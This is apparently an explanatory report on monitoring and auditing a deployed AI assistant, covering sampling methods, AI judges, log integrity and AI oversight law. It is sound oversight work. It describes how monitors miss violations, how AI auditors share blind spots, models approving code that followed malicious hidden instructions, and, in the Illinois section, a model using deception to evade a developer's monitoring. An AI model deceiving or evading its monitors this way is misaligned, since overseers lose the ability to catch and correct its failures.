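|---|---|---|
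| The supplier updates the model | The assistant may answer the same questions differently | The test questions from the last audit |
| The assistant gains a tool or permission, such as issuing refunds | A bad reply can now become a bad action | Limits on the action, and whether staff can reverse it |
| A new group starts using it, such as French-speaking customers | Earlier tests did not cover them | Test questions and real conversations in French |
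| An incident occurs, such as a fire after bad advice | A safeguard failed or never existed | Each step from the log to the response |
| A drift alarm goes off | The system's inputs or behaviour may have changed | Whether the error rate has risen |
| Engineers change the monitor or its threshold | Earlier estimates of recall may be wrong | The new monitor's scores on conversations that people have already labelled |

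Gomez and colleagues add triggers that concern the company's decisions, such as a release that went ahead without the required safety approval.

The retailer should define its triggers in advance. "Any major change" is too vague, because a team with a deadline can call almost any change minor. A better rule would require the head of audit to start a review within five working days of the supplier changing the model version. It should also require a review when small changes add up, for example at the tenth edit to the assistant's instructions since the last audit.

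Some triggers will be false alarms. If the retailer responded to twelve false drift alarms a year with full audits, it would spend $600,000. It could instead start with a quick check, such as repeating 200 test questions, and order a full audit only if the results are worse than before. Someone outside the team that runs the assistant should decide whether a full audit is needed.

Triggered audits can't replace scheduled ones, because a person or program has to notice the trigger. When updates to the withdrawn-products list stopped, nothing happened that would have raised an alarm. The retailer therefore also needs a maximum time between full audits, which the law sometimes sets. A triggered audit should reset that time limit only for the parts of the system it examined.

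### Choosing an interval with little evidence

There is no standard answer to how often a deployed system should be audited. In their NIST report, Rao and colleagues list when to monitor and re-evaluate as an open question. Workshop participants asked whether "continuous" really means continuous, and whether timing should depend on the calendar or on events. The report also cites research on when re-evaluation can stop, for example after a developer withdraws a model or releases a more powerful one.

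The formula gives a reliable answer only with good estimates of how often faults occur and how much harm they do. Suppose the retailer's audits found two faults last year. If faults occur independently, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.24 to 7.2 a year. With the same audit cost and harm, the best interval could be anywhere from about 2 to 12 months.

More records would narrow the range. If ten similar retailers pooled a year of audit results and found 20 faults in total, the range would be 3.4 to 5.4 months, assuming faults were equally common at all ten.

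## How do monitoring and audits correct each other?

The retailer can safely audit less often only if its monitor works, and it needs audits to check that. The auditor also needs the monitor, because nobody can read a million conversations a month and the alerts give the auditor a place to start.

### One turn of the cycle

Suppose the monitor raises 40 alerts a week about heaters and none about toasters, although customers ask about both equally often. The heater alerts suggest a weakness in the assistant, but the lack of toaster alerts may mean the monitor has one too, so the auditor should investigate both. Owotogbe and colleagues count monitoring outputs and logs among the evidence an audit can use.

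The auditor learns that a maker withdrew two toasters in May. Posing as a customer, the auditor asks 30 questions about them and traces what happened to each dangerous reply:

| What the auditor finds | What probably needs repair |
|---|---|
| The conversation is not in the log | Logging |
| It is in the log but has no score | The link between the log and the monitor |
| It has a low score | The monitor's rules, training or list of withdrawn products |
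| It raised an alert that nobody read | Staffing or the review procedure |

In this case, every dangerous reply is in the log with a low score, because the monitor's list doesn't include the toasters. Engineers add the toasters to the list and write a new rule that compares each customer's order record with the makers' notices. They then run the new monitor over the old log to find customers who have already received dangerous advice and to see how many extra false alarms the rule would cause.

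Alert counts alone can't show whether a repair worked. If the assistant still gives 1,000 dangerous replies a month but the new rule raises the monitor's recall from 60% to 90%, correct alerts rise from 600 to 900 and the assistant appears to have got worse. Running the old and new monitors side by side for a few weeks would show that the rise came from the monitor.

People can also read random samples of conversations from before and after the repair. If they find 10 violations in 10,000 conversations before and 2 in 10,000 after, chance alone would produce such a large difference only about 4% of the time. A fall from 10 to 5 would be inconclusive, because chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 30% of the time.

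Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, runs a similar cycle every day to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws a random sample of content, uses an AI model to label each item against a written policy, and has people check some of the labels. If the weekly estimate changes by more than a set amount, the system alerts an on-call employee. The AI model then labels the same items again, and human experts examine the violations that affected the estimate most.

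The response depends on the cause. If the policy was ambiguous, staff clarify it and update the AI model's instructions. They refer new kinds of abuse to the enforcement team and use labelling mistakes as test cases for improving the instructions. The system stores the sampled items, their labels, the reasons for those labels, and the policy and model versions, so staff can usually trace a problem without starting a new study.

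This is a company's account of its own system, which checks users' posts rather than an AI's replies. It shows that a large company can run such a cycle daily, but doesn't compare the results with those of a company that uses only monitoring or only audits.

### Why auditors must read conversations that raised no alert

The monitor's 10,890 alerts include 900 real violations, but recall also depends on the violations it missed. In this example it missed 100, but the retailer doesn't know that because they are among the 989,110 conversations that raised no alert.

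If the auditor reads 5,000 random unflagged conversations, there is a 60% chance that none of them contains a violation. By the 3/*n* rule, a clean sample of that size still allows a violation rate of 0.06%, or about 590 missed violations. Recall could therefore be as low as

900 / (900 + 590) ≈ 60%

At two minutes per conversation, the auditor would have spent 167 hours reading and could say only that recall was probably at least 60%, when it is really 90%.

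### Looking just below the alert threshold

The auditor can do better by using the monitor's scores. At the "low" threshold in the earlier example, the monitor would have flagged 50,920 conversations, including 970 violations. At the "medium" threshold it uses, it flags 10,890, including 900 violations. The 40,030 conversations between the two thresholds therefore contain 70 of the 100 missed violations.

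A random sample of 5,000 unflagged conversations would include only about 200 of these near misses. The auditor could instead choose 1,200 of them at random, and take the other 3,800 conversations from the rest:

| Unflagged conversations | Total | Missed violations | Sample | Average violations in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 40,030 | 70 | 1,200 | 2.1 |
| Lower scores | 949,080 | 30 | 3,800 | 0.1 |

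The chance of finding at least one violation rises from 40% to 89%. The auditor then has to correct for the uneven sampling. Each violation found in the near-miss group represents 40,030/1,200 ≈ 33 violations, and each one found in the other group represents 949,080/3,800 ≈ 250. If the auditor finds two violations, both in the near-miss group, the estimate is 67 missed violations, compared with almost 400 without the correction.

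This method also makes the estimate more precise. Its standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth, drops from 141 missed violations to 99. To match this with ordinary random sampling, the auditor would have to read about 10,000 conversations.

Pinterest uses a version of this method. Dobi and colleagues give each item a sampling weight of

weight = number of views × (risk score + a small constant)

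The constant gives even items with very low scores a chance of selection. Across three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples of the same size drawn by views alone. In a simulation, this method also made the uncertainty range 46% narrower than sampling by views alone. But relying too much on the scores can widen the range. Raising the score to the fourth power made it 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score, because a few low-scoring items then had a very large influence on the estimate.

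Other researchers have designed methods for even rarer cases. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) considers tasks with one positive case among a million or more negatives, and updates the sampling plan as new labels arrive. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) also uses weighted sampling to measure how well a classifier recognises rare categories when there is money for only a few labels.

Scores can't help the auditor find a complete blind spot, because a monitor gives low scores to violations it doesn't recognise. In the table above, even if the auditor sampled 3,800 conversations from the low-score group and found no violations, the group could still contain about 750 that the monitor missed. The auditor needs a source of information that doesn't depend on the monitor.

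In this example, the auditor can use the makers' safety notices and the retailer's order records to identify the 5,000 conversations about withdrawn products, which contain all 1,000 violations. Suppose 4,000 of those conversations raised no alert. If the auditor reads a random 400 of them and finds ten violations, the estimate is 100 missed violations and 90% recall, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 83% to 95%. The auditor learns more from these 400 conversations than from the earlier random sample of 5,000, provided that the list of withdrawn products is complete.

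### Prediction-powered inference

The retailer may also want to know the overall violation rate. It can correct the monitor's figure with a small sample that people have labelled, as in the earlier example of an AI judge that missed some errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the general method, which takes the monitor's average over all cases and subtracts its average error on the labelled sample:

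corrected rate = (1/*N*) × Σ *f*(*x̃*ⱼ) − (1/*n*) × Σ (*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of conversations the monitor has checked, and *x̃*ⱼ is one of them. *f* is 1 if the monitor flags a conversation and 0 if it doesn't. The labelled sample has *n* conversations, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if conversation *x*ᵢ really contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't.

The retailer's monitor flags 1.089% of all conversations. In a random sample of 10,000, it flags 109 conversations, or 1.09%, while people find ten violations, or 0.10%. The monitor's average error is therefore 0.99 percentage points, and the corrected rate is

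1.089% − 0.99% = 0.099%

That is 990 violations a month, very close to the true figure of 1,000.

The sample has to be random. If the auditor labelled only conversations that had raised alerts, about 92% of them would be false alarms, and the formula would give a violation rate of −91%. A less obvious mistake, such as sampling only conversations in English, might produce a believable but wrong answer. The method also assumes that the monitor was not trained on the labelled sample. Otherwise, it would probably make fewer errors on that sample than on other conversations, and the correction would be wrong.

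The 95% confidence interval is

corrected rate ± 1.96 × √(*σ*²₍f−y₎/*n* + *σ*²₍f₎/*N*)

where *σ*²₍f−y₎ is the variance of the monitor's errors and *σ*²₍f₎ is the variance of its flags. If the monitor caught nine of the ten violations in the sample, the margin is about ±0.20 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.3%. The human labels alone would give 0.10% ± 0.06, which is three times as precise. The monitor's 100 false alarms in the sample add more noise than its nine correct flags remove.

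Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by adding a weight, λ:

corrected rate = rate in human labels + λ × (flag rate overall − flag rate in sample)

With λ = 1, this is the original method, and with λ = 0, it ignores the monitor. The best value is

λ = Cov(*y*, *f*) / ((1 + *n*/*N*) × Var(*f*))

where Cov(*y*, *f*) measures how closely the monitor's flags match the human labels. For the retailer, λ is only about 0.08, so the monitor has little influence. The table compares the margins of error with those for a hypothetical monitor that has 95% recall and 95% precision:

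| Method | Retailer's monitor | More accurate monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±0.06 points | ±0.06 points |
| Original method | ±0.20 points | ±0.02 points |
| Weighted method | ±0.06 points | ±0.02 points |

These margins are approximate because the sample contains few violations. They show that the weighted method protects the retailer from a noisy monitor but doesn't make that monitor much more useful. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* found a similar effect when it used language models to help monitor a question-answering model. More accurate monitoring models gave tighter limits on the question-answering model's error rate.

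Because the retailer's reviewers have already labelled every alert, the auditor could instead draw all 10,000 conversations from the unflagged ones. If one of them contained a violation, the estimated total would be 999 violations, with a range of about 0.09% to 0.145% for the violation rate. Ten violations in an ordinary random sample would give a wider range of 0.05% to 0.18%. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) extends the correction to samples that deliberately include more of some groups than others.

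*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) takes a different approach, based on the judge's measured error rates. In this report's terms, the formula is

true rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

For the retailer, this gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%. But if the auditor estimates the false positive rate as 0.9% instead of 1%, the result more than doubles to 0.21%. An estimate of 1.1% gives a negative violation rate. Dobi and colleagues likewise find that for rare violations, the false positive rate affects the result much more than recall does. They therefore treat any sudden rise in violations as suspect until staff have checked the labels.

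*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying one model's correction to another without a good reason. So if the supplier updates the retailer's assistant, the auditor should label a new sample.

### Shared blind spots

An AI auditor could read far more conversations than a person, but it might make the same mistakes as the monitor. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families. They had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answers came from the majority vote of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

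effective judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With *k* = 9 and *φ* = 0.391, the result is 2.18.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such case.

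*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones in a different test, and that changing the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more alike as models became more capable.

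None of these experiments tested live monitors, so the correlation may be different for the retailer. As a rough example of why it matters, suppose the monitor and an AI auditor each miss 100 of the 1,000 violations. If their errors are independent, about 10 violations escape both. With a correlation of 0.39, about 45 do. If they are the same model with the same instructions, they might miss the same 100, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the monitor had 100% recall.

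Having a model check its own work is another risk. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate code and actions such as sending emails. In one coding test, a model's AUROC for separating correct from incorrect code was 0.99 when it saw its own code in a new conversation, but 0.89 when it rated the code in the same response that produced it. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious hidden instructions when the conversation implied that the code was their own. The effect was weaker or absent for work by other models or people, so testing a monitor on a fixed set of examples could make it look better than it is.

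The two available studies have conflicting results on whether naming the author affects how a model judges a piece of work. Khullar and colleagues found that explicitly telling a model that it wrote something had little effect. But Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that models gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another model's, regardless of who had produced it. Their test used sets of story requirements chosen from a shared list, so writing style couldn't reveal the author. When they removed the labels, the models no longer favoured their own work. The retailer can reduce both risks by giving the AI auditor each conversation in a new session, without saying which model wrote the replies.

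Vadlamani and colleagues ask who audits the auditor when the auditor is an AI model. For the retailer, the main safeguard is to have people read a random sample of conversations, including ones that both the monitor and the AI auditor classified as harmless. Using different models for monitoring and auditing may also help, but the auditor should check how often the two models make the same mistakes on labelled examples.

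People can share blind spots too. If the team that built the monitor also audits it, it may overlook electric shocks both times. Someone outside the team should write the audit's definition of a violation, using the makers' notices, before reading the monitor's rules.

### Missing and altered logs

If a conversation is missing from the log, neither a new monitor nor an auditor can find a violation in it later. The auditor can look for gaps by comparing the log with a record kept elsewhere. For example, if the supplier charged the retailer for 1,000,000 conversations but the log contains 940,000, the auditor should find out what happened to the other 60,000. If logging fails mainly when customers attach photos, the logged conversations won't be a random sample.

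Monitoring can count every case and still leave out information that an audit needs. For example, the logs that Foalem and colleagues examined didn't record differences between groups, and a later audit can't recover measurements that nobody took. After each audit, the auditor should list any questions the log couldn't answer so that engineers can start recording the missing information.

Someone could also alter the log to hide a mistake. One way to detect this is a hash chain. A hash function turns a record into a short code, and even a tiny change to the record almost always produces a different code. The logging software computes

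code for entry *i* = hash(entry *i*, code for entry *i* − 1)

Each code depends on the one before it, so changing an entry from March would change every later code. A dishonest employee could recompute them all, so the software should send the latest code each day to someone outside the team, such as the auditor. The auditor can then recompute the codes from the log and check that they match the ones received.

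This protects entries only after the software has written them. It can't reveal a conversation the software never logged or a false entry that someone added at the start, so the auditor still needs to compare the log with outside records and send test conversations.

### Monitors tuned to the audit

Once engineers know how the auditor will judge a monitor, they may improve its score without making customers safer. If the auditor reports only precision, the engineers could raise it from 8% to 80% by moving the threshold from "medium" to "very high". But the monitor would then miss 600 violations instead of 100.

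They could also add the auditor's 30 toaster questions to the monitor's training data. The monitor might then flag every dangerous answer to those questions at the next audit but still miss the same advice in different words. Vadlamani and colleagues cite an older example of a disputed test result, Pendragon's case against Sun Microsystems over the CaffeineMark benchmark in the 1990s.

The auditor should measure both recall and the false positive rate on new conversations, chosen after the engineers have frozen the monitor's version and threshold. Engineers need to see some of the violations the monitor missed to repair it, but the auditor can keep others secret for the next test. If recall is 95% on the examples the engineers have seen and 70% on the secret ones, they have probably fitted the monitor to the examples they saw.

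### Findings that nobody has to act on

An accurate audit changes nothing if the retailer ignores it. That may happen because the employee who could fix a fault has other deadlines, or because the manager who could order the repair doesn't want to switch off a popular feature.

Pinterest's system alerts a particular on-call employee, which establishes who should look into a change. The retailer also has to decide who must repair a fault, by when, and what happens if they don't. For an outdated list of withdrawn products, it could adopt these rules:

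- A named manager has seven days to have the list corrected.
- If the deadline passes, the assistant stops answering safety questions and transfers those customers to staff.
- If the manager wants to accept the risk, the board has to approve the decision in writing.
- Only the auditor can mark the problem as solved, after checking new conversations.

The automatic transfer matters most, because it protects customers even if nobody at the company responds. The retailer should test it in advance and make sure enough staff are available to take the calls.

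## What do laws and official guidance require?

A law can make a company act on an audit finding its managers would rather ignore, but few AI laws would require the appliance retailer to monitor or audit its assistant. Most of the monitoring duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess borrowers, and a shopping assistant probably isn't one. New US state laws on advanced AI cover only companies that develop very large models. Consumer and product-safety law still applies to the retailer, but it doesn't specify how to check an AI system.

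The retailer would have more duties if it also used AI to help choose its staff.

### Rules that mainly require monitoring

Suppose the retailer buys software that ranks job applicants. Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. They share four main duties after the software goes into use:

| Duty | Who must act | How often, or how fast |
|---|---|---|
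| Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | The provider builds in automatic logging, and each company keeps the logs it controls | Throughout the system's life, keeping each log for at least six months |
| Monitoring in use (Article 26) | The deployer, following the provider's instructions | No set interval |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | The provider | Throughout the system's life, with no set interval |
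| Serious-incident reports (Article 73) | The provider, to a national authority | Within 15 days of learning of the incident, 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

If the retailer has reason to think the software endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using the software and tell the provider and the national authority.

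The current rules on post-market monitoring, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, require the provider to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on the system's performance, which may come from deployers or other sources. The provider must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements and, where relevant, analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider must set out how it will do this in a written plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation.

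This does not have to be live monitoring. A provider might comply by collecting results from its customers every three months and analysing them carefully, even though it would find bad decisions too late to stop them.

None of these duties applies to the ranking software yet. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. A system already on the market before its deadline is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly.

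The Omnibus also weakened the rules on the monitoring plan. The earlier wording, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the European Commission to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template, which could leave providers of hiring software only three months to use it.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for yearly audits. If the ranking software starts rejecting qualified older applicants on 12 April and an auditor arrives the following 12 January, a retailer that keeps logs for only six months will have none from before 12 July. The auditor might find the fault but couldn't identify everyone it affected. A company that plans yearly audits should keep its logs for more than a year, if privacy law allows.

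For most high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, the provider checks its own system before selling it, and no outside auditor has to check it later. Some biometric systems need an outside assessment. National authorities can investigate any high-risk system and demand the logs that the provider controls. Companies that breach their main duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, although smaller companies have a lower limit.

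California and New York regulate the developers of advanced models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says their laws share a template with a newer one in Illinois. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, within 72 hours in New York and normally within 15 days in California. Neither law requires an independent audit, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes.

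A duty to report incidents can also give a company a reason not to look for them. Under the AI Act, the 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the provider learns of an incident, so a provider with a poor monitor may have fewer reports to write. Article 72 reduces this problem by also requiring the provider to collect evidence.

### Rules that require audits

The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits every year. It covers very large online platforms and search engines, including the algorithms they use to recommend and remove content. The Illinois General Assembly's new *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, also requires yearly independent audits. New York City's hiring law requires a yearly bias audit of some hiring tools.

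| | Digital Services Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Status | Already applies | Audits begin on 1 January 2028 |
| What the auditor judges | Whether the platform meets its duties, including reducing risks from its algorithms | Whether the developer meets the law's requirements and follows its own safety framework |
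| Publication | Within three months of the company receiving the report | Within 30 days, as a summary and a redacted report |
| Response to recommendations | A written response within one month, with reasons for rejecting any of them | None required |
| Who enforces it | Mainly the European Commission | The Illinois Attorney General |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide yearly turnover | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |

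Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the audit rule covers. The damage to a company's reputation could be greater, because the public will be able to read the auditor's findings.

To limit conflicts of interest, Illinois's SB 315 bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can choose a different one the following year. The law has none of the safeguards from the Gujarat factory experiment, such as random assignment of auditors.

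The auditor judges whether a developer has followed its own framework, which is also a narrower question than whether its models are safe. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer defines dangerous capabilities, reduces risks and responds to incidents. But the developer sets its own thresholds, so it could follow a weak framework faithfully and pass the audit. The auditor does have to assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework.

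The law also imposes duties that apply between these audits. A developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish a report before it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

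A developer must report a critical safety incident if a model uses deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. Such an incident is especially hard to report if the deception works. The yearly auditor might find it by comparing the monitor's records with another system's logs, but the law does not specifically require that check.

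The US Congress may replace these state rules. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that House members introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would require incident reports, continuing risk assessments and independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, an independent organisation would have to decide whether a company's safety measures were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. This is harder to judge than whether the company followed its own framework.

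Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the bill was still in a House committee on 17 September and that its sponsor hoped for a hearing in November. The office of one of its co-sponsors said that the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Illinois has partly prepared for this by letting developers satisfy SB 315 by following a federal rule that the state has designated as equivalent. The federal rule must include independent audits at least as strict as those in SB 315.

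California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI systems and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, another California bill from that year, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct by them, but it would not have required any company to hire an auditor. Neither bill became law in 2025, and in July 2026 Latham & Watkins still found no equivalent of the Illinois audit in California law.

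A voluntary agreement overlaps with some of these requirements. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The Accord isn't legally enforceable, so its effect depends on how the companies carry it out.

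### Rules and guidance that join the two

US bank supervisors combined monitoring with periodic review long before most of these laws existed. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on statistical models, such as those that predict whether a borrower will repay (OCC, 2011). It told banks to monitor each model in use, at a frequency that suited its risks. Among other checks, banks were to count how often staff overrode a model's result, because frequent overrides can mean the model needs revision.

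The guidance also told banks to review every model at least once a year. The reviewer had to assess whether the model was working as intended and whether the existing checks on it were sufficient. Reviewing those checks is very close to having an auditor test the monitor. The review could be brief if earlier work was still valid, but material changes to a model needed their own validation. People with no stake in the outcome were generally supposed to do the validation, or at least review it critically.

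On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and a third agency, replaced that text. The new guidance keeps ongoing monitoring and independent challenge, but it drops the yearly minimum and lets the timing vary with the model. It is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticize banks just for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or broken laws.

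The new guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. It would therefore not cover a bank's version of the retailer's assistant. In November 2026, the OCC issued a separate framework for examiners who assess such systems. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, it covers continuing monitoring, tests of controls, and records that would let a bank reconstruct an AI system's significant actions. The framework creates no new requirements, but examiners can still question banks about these systems. A Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), cites unnamed sources who said US regulators were asking banks whether they could track and audit the decisions of AI agents.

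The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines live monitoring with periodic audits for developers of the most advanced models. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to monitor their models after release and to give independent outside evaluators free access for this purpose. They also assess at least once a year whether their safety framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. For their most capable models, they update a risk report for the Commission's AI Office at least every six months, with some exceptions. Major changes can require an earlier update.

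Developers can do the yearly assessment themselves, so it isn't necessarily an independent audit. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act requires every developer of such a model to assess its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, and can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In the US, some changes to medical AI products don't need a new review. Since December 2022, the law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. For example, a manufacturer might expect to retrain its X-ray software on images from a new scanner. Its plan would describe the change, the data and tests it will use, the results needed to pass, and the risks. If the FDA approves the plan and the retrained software passes those tests, the manufacturer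 can release it without applying again. A change outside the plan may need a new application, and the FDA can act against a manufacturer that releases such a change without a required application.

This works like a triggered audit whose criteria the manufacturer and the regulator have agreed in advance, except that the manufacturer runs the tests. The FDA's guidance on these plans also recommends explaining how the manufacturer will monitor performance after an update, where appropriate. Separate rules require manufacturers to investigate complaints, audit their quality systems at planned intervals, and report deaths and serious injuries, normally within 30 days. The FDA can also inspect manufacturers. But the rules for change plans set no standard interval for checking whether an unchanged model has become less accurate.

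### What the rules leave open

None of these rules sets a minimum recall for a monitor. A provider could write a detailed plan under Article 72 and still run a monitor that misses 60% of failures, and the Article sets no threshold an authority could use to reject it. A single minimum wouldn't suit every system, but a law could require each company to estimate its monitor's recall and publish the result.

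The rules also don't specify how much evidence an auditor needs. SB 315 requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but sets no minimum sample size. Finding no problems in 30,000 conversations supports a much stronger claim than finding none in 300. The law does require the report to describe the auditor's methods and the information the auditor reviewed, so readers could judge the sample for themselves unless the developer removes those details to protect trade secrets or security.

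Auditors' access to logs is also uncertain. The Illinois auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, which might include logs of how people use a model, but the law doesn't mention them. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may forbid the auditor from copying materials or taking notes. These limits can protect customers' data and the model itself. But an auditor who can't copy logs can't run independent software on them elsewhere, and may have to rely on the developer's tools to search millions of conversations.

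## How well has oversight worked in hiring and medicine?

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required yearly bias audits of some hiring software. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, the city was the first place in the world to require such audits of commercial AI products. The law requires no live monitoring between audits, so its record shows what a yearly audit can do alone. In US hospitals, software predicts illness around the clock, but many hospitals have never checked its accuracy for their own patients.

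### What New York's audits measure

Suppose the appliance retailer uses its ranking software to fill jobs at an office in New York City. Local Law 144 covers the software if the retailer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a manager's opinion. An independent auditor must then examine the software every year, and the retailer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software.

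The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

If the software selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/50 = 0.6. For software that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two.

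US employers often treat 0.8 as a warning level because of the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in federal discrimination cases. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the retailer could post a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the software, although applicants could still sue under other laws.

The impact ratio doesn't show whether the software picks good candidates. Software that chose people at random would score close to 1. The audit also leaves out age, so it would not have caught the software in the first US case of algorithmic hiring bias, which automatically rejected older applicants. The employer settled that case in 2023.

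A yearly figure can also hide a recent change. Suppose the software selects 50% of both sexes for nine months, until an update cuts the rate for women to 30%. The auditor arrives three months later. If equal numbers apply each month, the rate for women over the year is

(9 × 50% + 3 × 30%) / 12 = 45%

The impact ratio is 45/50 = 0.9, which looks acceptable, but for current applicants it is 0.6. The retailer could even leave out the last three months. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law lets employers exclude particular periods if they disclose the choice. A monthly check would probably have caught the change at once, because with 100 applicants of each sex, chance alone would produce such a large gap only about 0.4% of the time.

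Pooling data can also hide a problem. Employers that use the same vendor's software may share an audit if each contributes its own data. If the retailer supplies 5% of the applicants and the software disadvantages women only there, the pooled rate for women is 49% and the ratio is 0.98.

A small group's ratio can fall below 0.8 by chance. Suppose 15 people from one ethnic group apply, and each has the same 50% chance of selection as everyone else. There is a 15% chance that the software selects five or fewer of them, which would give a ratio below 0.8. The city therefore lets auditors omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data. In the reports that *Null Compliance* examined, auditors used this exception to omit 20% of the ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

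An auditor who finds a low ratio may be unable to explain it. Most employers rent their software, and the law places duties on the employer, not the vendor. The employer and its auditor therefore rarely have direct access to the model or its training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

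### Few employers posted an audit

*Null Compliance* started with employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates and added others, such as leading providers of internships. It then removed businesses far from New York and drew a random sample of 391. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 trained students looked for each employer's audit report and its notice to applicants.

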